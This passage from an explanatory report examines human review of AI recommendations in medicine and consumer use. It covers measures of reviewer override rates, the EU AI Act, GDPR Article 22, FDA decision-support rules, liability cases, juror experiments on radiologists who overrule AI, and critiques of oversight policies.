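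| Overrides fall to almost nothing. | The AI has improved. | Have a specialist recheck a random sample of accepted recommendations, and plant some errors. If reviewers are missing errors, find out whether anyone penalises them for overriding. If errors have become very rare, consider ending routine review. |
| Reviewers can't give a reason for a decision. | They recognise a familiar pattern but find it hard to put into words. | Ask about a few random decisions straight away, including acceptances, and compare the answers with the record. Train reviewers who lack the knowledge, or pass the cases to somebody who has it. |
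| Results get worse when the AI is off. | The AI was helping. | Compare reviewers with their own unaided results from before the AI arrived. If those have fallen too, schedule regular practice without it. |

An override rate far below the AI's error rate shows that reviewers are missing most of the errors. Suppose an AI errs in 10% of cases and reviewers override one recommendation in 200. Even if every override is justified, they catch at most 5% of the errors. A higher rate doesn't show that the check works, because the overrides may be as badly chosen as B's.

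Clinics and companies should also calculate these figures separately for each kind of recommendation. *Meaningful human involvement*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, describes a hiring manager who weighs up a successful candidate's score, profile and responses but rejects another candidate with one click because of a low automated score. The average review time could look adequate even though nobody had really considered the rejected candidates. Doctors might similarly examine every suggested clot but accept every "no clot" without checking, which is where a missed error would do the most harm.

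A reviewer's reason is useful only if it refers to the case. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises the regulator's advice that reviewers should take part in checking a recommendation and not "routinely" apply it. "The score was low" only repeats the recommendation, but "the bruise suggests a torn muscle" can be compared with the patient's notes. That comparison is necessary because people can sincerely remember evidence they never saw, as the pilots did after the false fire warnings.

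A clinic can test whether doctors have lost skill by having them read old scans both with and without the AI. This avoids switching off the AI for real patients, who would lose any benefit it provides. Kim and colleagues left at least four weeks between the two readings, which makes doctors less likely to remember the scans.

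## Who is legally responsible for the final decision

When a doctor acts on AI advice and a patient gets hurt, the doctor is usually legally responsible, often along with the hospital. Someone who cooks a chatbot's recipe at home has much less legal protection. Some laws require that a person be able to check an AI's output, while others determine who pays when the check fails. The person who has to check the output doesn't always have the most control over the result.

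### European rules

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which developers must design so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the system too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

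Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A developer might try to satisfy the awareness requirement with a training course, but training didn't stop the planted errors from misleading doctors in the Pakistani trial. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also object that the requirement falls mainly on developers, although the organisation using the system controls many causes of automation bias, such as a heavy workload. Another article of the Act does require that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

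None of this binds developers of medical AI yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives employment, education and access to essential services as examples of listed uses. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, confirms that medical devices belong to the later group, so the clinic's diagnostic model for swollen legs would probably have to comply from August 2028. That could still change. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a proposal to make medical device law the main framework for such products.

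Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then they can contest the result and ask for a human to step in. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on health data.

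Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation can avoid it by having a person make the decision. This gives the organisation a reason to add a reviewer who changes nothing. British regulators have warned that a reviewer who routinely applies the AI's recommendation doesn't count as human involvement. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. So a recommendation can legally count as a decision when the person with the final say hardly ever departs from it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposed changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation.

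### American rules

In 2016 Congress exempted some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. The latest version of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. It dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued only three weeks earlier. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

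1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

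For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how well it did in tests. The software should also point out anything missing or unusual in the patient's information. Software for urgent decisions can't meet this condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA adds that urgency makes automation bias worse. The evidence for that is thin, but the lack of time is reason enough for the rule.

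Suppose a model suggests diagnoses for a swollen calf from the findings a doctor types in. The model might not count as a medical device if the doctor can see which findings and guidelines it used. If it also reads the ultrasound scan, it is a device. Even without the scan, it may be a device because a suspected clot can be urgent. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as "time critical".

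The exemption lets some diagnostic software reach doctors without FDA review because a doctor can check its advice. Yet the FDA doesn't generally expect evidence that doctors catch the software's mistakes. It says only that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for the advice. As the skin disease study showed, someone who can read the reasons for the advice may still miss an error in it.

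Software that advises patients directly is a medical device under the guidance, but the FDA chooses not to enforce its device requirements for some low-risk products. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the proposed approach as weighing how independently a device acts against how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, whose members include device makers, supports the approach but wants changes.

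Some states go further and reserve particular decisions for clinicians. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, a health insurer can use AI when reviewing treatment requests, but only a licensed physician or another qualified professional can refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. An Illinois law from August 2025 prohibits AI from making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy, though licensed therapists can use it for administrative work. Utah has moved in the opposite direction with its pilot of automated prescription renewals.

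Rules like California's make it clear who has to decide, but how carefully that person decides is harder to enforce. The California law requires the professional to consider the patient's own medical history, but an outsider may not be able to tell whether a refusal came after 20 minutes of reading or 20 seconds.

### Recipes, restaurants and diagnoses under these rules

| | Recipe | Restaurant suggestion | Diagnosis |
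|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Applies from August 2028 to most diagnostic software that counts as a medical device |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Doesn't apply, because the cook decides | Doesn't apply, because the diner decides and little is at stake | Applies if no person really makes the decision |
| FDA device rules | Don't apply to ordinary cooking, but may apply to a diet meant to treat a disease | Don't apply | Apply if the software reads scans, supports urgent decisions or advises patients, with some exceptions for low-risk products |
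| Who is likely to answer for a mistake | Unsettled | Usually nobody | The doctor and the hospital, and sometimes the manufacturer |

General advice about diet or exercise may also fall under the FDA's policy on "general wellness" products. According to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, the agency doesn't intend to examine whether such products are devices. In the EU, the companies behind chatbots have had to make clear since August 2026 that people are dealing with an AI, but this disclosure doesn't help a cook find out whether a pesto contains nuts.

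If a recipe hurts someone, the injured person would have to rely on general consumer and injury law, and older cases about books and newspapers suggest the claim might fail. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two Americans needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose which ones to eat. The court found the publisher not liable because the ideas in a book aren't a product and the publisher had no duty to check them. In 2021 the EU's highest court reached a similar conclusion about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

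Courts may treat chatbots differently, because the company behind a chatbot designs the software that writes the advice. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbot expressed. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that treat software as a product. But the rules exclude information, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's "nut-free" recipe that contains hazelnuts counts as defective software or only as false information.

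Disclaimers protect companies less than their wording suggests. In Britain, a company can't use its terms to escape liability for a death or injury caused by its negligence, and EU law is similarly strict about such terms. American law varies more, and a clear warning can help a company argue that the user knew the risk. But under US Federal Trade Commission policy, small print doesn't cure a misleading headline, so an app that displays "nut-free" in large letters can't rely on a line in its terms to correct a misleading label. A guest with a nut allergy probably never saw the terms, and a contract doesn't normally bind someone who didn't agree to it.

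A disclaimer can matter more before anything goes wrong, because it can affect whether software is regulated as a medical device. That depends largely on what the maker intends the software for, so stating that a chatbot isn't for diagnosis helps keep it outside the device rules, even though the man with the swollen calf may still ask it for a diagnosis.

When a restaurant suggestion is wrong, the loss is usually too small for anyone to pursue. The law concentrates on deception, such as presenting paid placement as an impartial recommendation. A business may also be liable for what its own chatbot tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers.

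EU law requires manufacturers to declare major allergens on packaged food, and restaurants to provide the same information about their dishes. A manufacturer or restaurant that gets this wrong has broken a specific legal duty, which is another reason to check the label or ask the staff about an allergy.

### What jurors think of a doctor who overrules the AI

In an American malpractice case, jurors decide whether a doctor used the care and skill that doctors ordinarily use. An experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026 tested how that judgement changes when the doctor has overruled an AI that was right. In the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people acting as jurors read an invented case. A 50-year-old came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but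 the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that worsened the bleeding, and was left with permanent brain damage.

The patient, the scan and the final mistake were the same for all jurors, and the researchers varied only how the radiologist had read the scan. Some jurors learned that she had read it once, with the AI's result in front of her, and others that she had read it alone first and then again with the AI's result. In the first group, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) found that she had failed in her duty to the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the second. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

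AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may favor a deliberate process and see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. The deference explanation doesn't fit, because this radiologist had overruled the AI. Jurors may simply have thought that two readings showed more care than one. Testing whether it matters that the first reading was done without AI would require a third group in which she read the scan twice with the AI's result in view.

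Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with more than 1,300 people that helps show how much disagreeing with AI adds to a radiologist's legal risk. In a similar case of a missed brain bleed, about 56% sided with the patient when nobody had used AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. Reading the scan twice therefore seems to bring the risk back to roughly what it would be without AI, as AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) also notes, though this compares figures from separate experiments.

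A radiologist who knows these numbers has a reason to accept every alert. Suppose an AI flags bleeds on 100 scans that she believes are clear, and it is right about 12 of them. If she overrules all 100 alerts, she misses 12 bleeds, and in each case a lawyer can show the jury the alert she overruled. If she accepts them all, she misses none, but 88 patients may go without a drug that could have limited the damage from their stroke. Those patients could also sue, but they would have to discover that the alert was false and prove that the drug would have helped.

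Neither experiment included a radiologist who followed a false alert. In older experiments by Tobia and colleagues, described in Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, potential jurors favourably viewed doctors who used AI advice. If that also holds when the advice is wrong, accepting every alert would be legally safer for the doctor even when it is worse for patients.

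A doctor who agrees with the AI can still be blamed. Half the jurors blamed the radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed, but only a third did when they also learned how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan. A hospital that measures its AI's error rates can therefore use them to defend its doctors as well as to protect its patients. If a doctor overruled an alert, the useful figure would be the share of alerts that are false, which is 88% in the example.

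Reading every scan twice takes time, and the record of the first reading could count against the doctor. If she first got the answer right and then changed it to match the AI's wrong answer, a lawyer could show that she had known better. Real trials also differ a good deal from these experiments. The participants read a short case online and never heard witnesses or argued with other jurors, and most real claims end before reaching a jury.

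### Whether human review excuses a bad system

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows them. He surveyed 40 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms, though the evidence suggests people can't do so in the way the policies require. An agency can then defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews each case. The official doesn't catch the faults, but her presence makes it easier for the agency to adopt the system without asking whether anyone should use it.

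The researcher Johannes Walter says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is looking over it. The FDA's exemption could have this effect if doctors rarely use their chance to review the reasons for the software's recommendations.

Green's claim about what people can do is too broad for medicine. The doctors in the skin disease study resisted most of the AI's errors that had no apparent support. But even if some reviewers catch errors, his argument still applies wherever an organisation relies on a check without knowing whether it works.

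*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but no instrument in the control room showed the water level directly. The operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but designers had left out the instrument they needed, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

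*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reviewer who approved 300 of an AI system's proposals a day, or about one every minute and a half over an eight-hour day. A doctor with a few seconds for each AI result is in a similar position. The book argues that the reviewer's approvals are evidence that the organisation designed the oversight badly, and that under the GDPR the organisation remains accountable for how it handles people's data, whatever she approves.

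It is uncertain whether courts will see it that way. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which considered British and Irish law in 2020, found courts reluctant to hold developers liable for medical AI. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

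Green recommends testing human oversight before relying on it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the task and that the proposed reviewers can catch its errors. A hospital could test both with old cases and planted mistakes. If the reviewers fail, the hospital could give them more time, narrow what the system does, or not use it. Testing costs money and can delay a useful system, so it makes most sense where an undetected error would seriously hurt someone.

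To address Elish's problem, the law should place duties on the people who have more control than the reviewer. Developers can find out where a model fails and tell its users, and hospitals decide how many cases each doctor reviews. If these duties carry real penalties, a company has less to gain from putting a powerless reviewer between itself and the patient. The AI Act divides duties between developers and users, but that part won't apply to medical devices for nearly two years.

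There is also a good argument for keeping one named person responsible. An AI can't be sued or lose a licence, and when a developer, a hospital and a data supplier all had a part in a decision, each can blame the others. *Better together* argues that assigning oversight to a person can provide accountability that the AI can't, though it finds that the AI Act only partly achieves this. The American Medical Association's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) also insists that physicians stay responsible for clinical judgement. The association has an interest in keeping that role for its members, but patients benefit from knowing whom to ask for an explanation.

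Naming a responsible person helps only if she has the time, information and authority to change the outcome. The trial of responsibility statements suggested that responsibility alone may not improve decisions. In the clinic, it would be fair to hold the doctor responsible for ignoring a bruise she had seen, and the medical director responsible for giving her 90 seconds per patient. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation that uses an AI agent and the person who reviews its actions.
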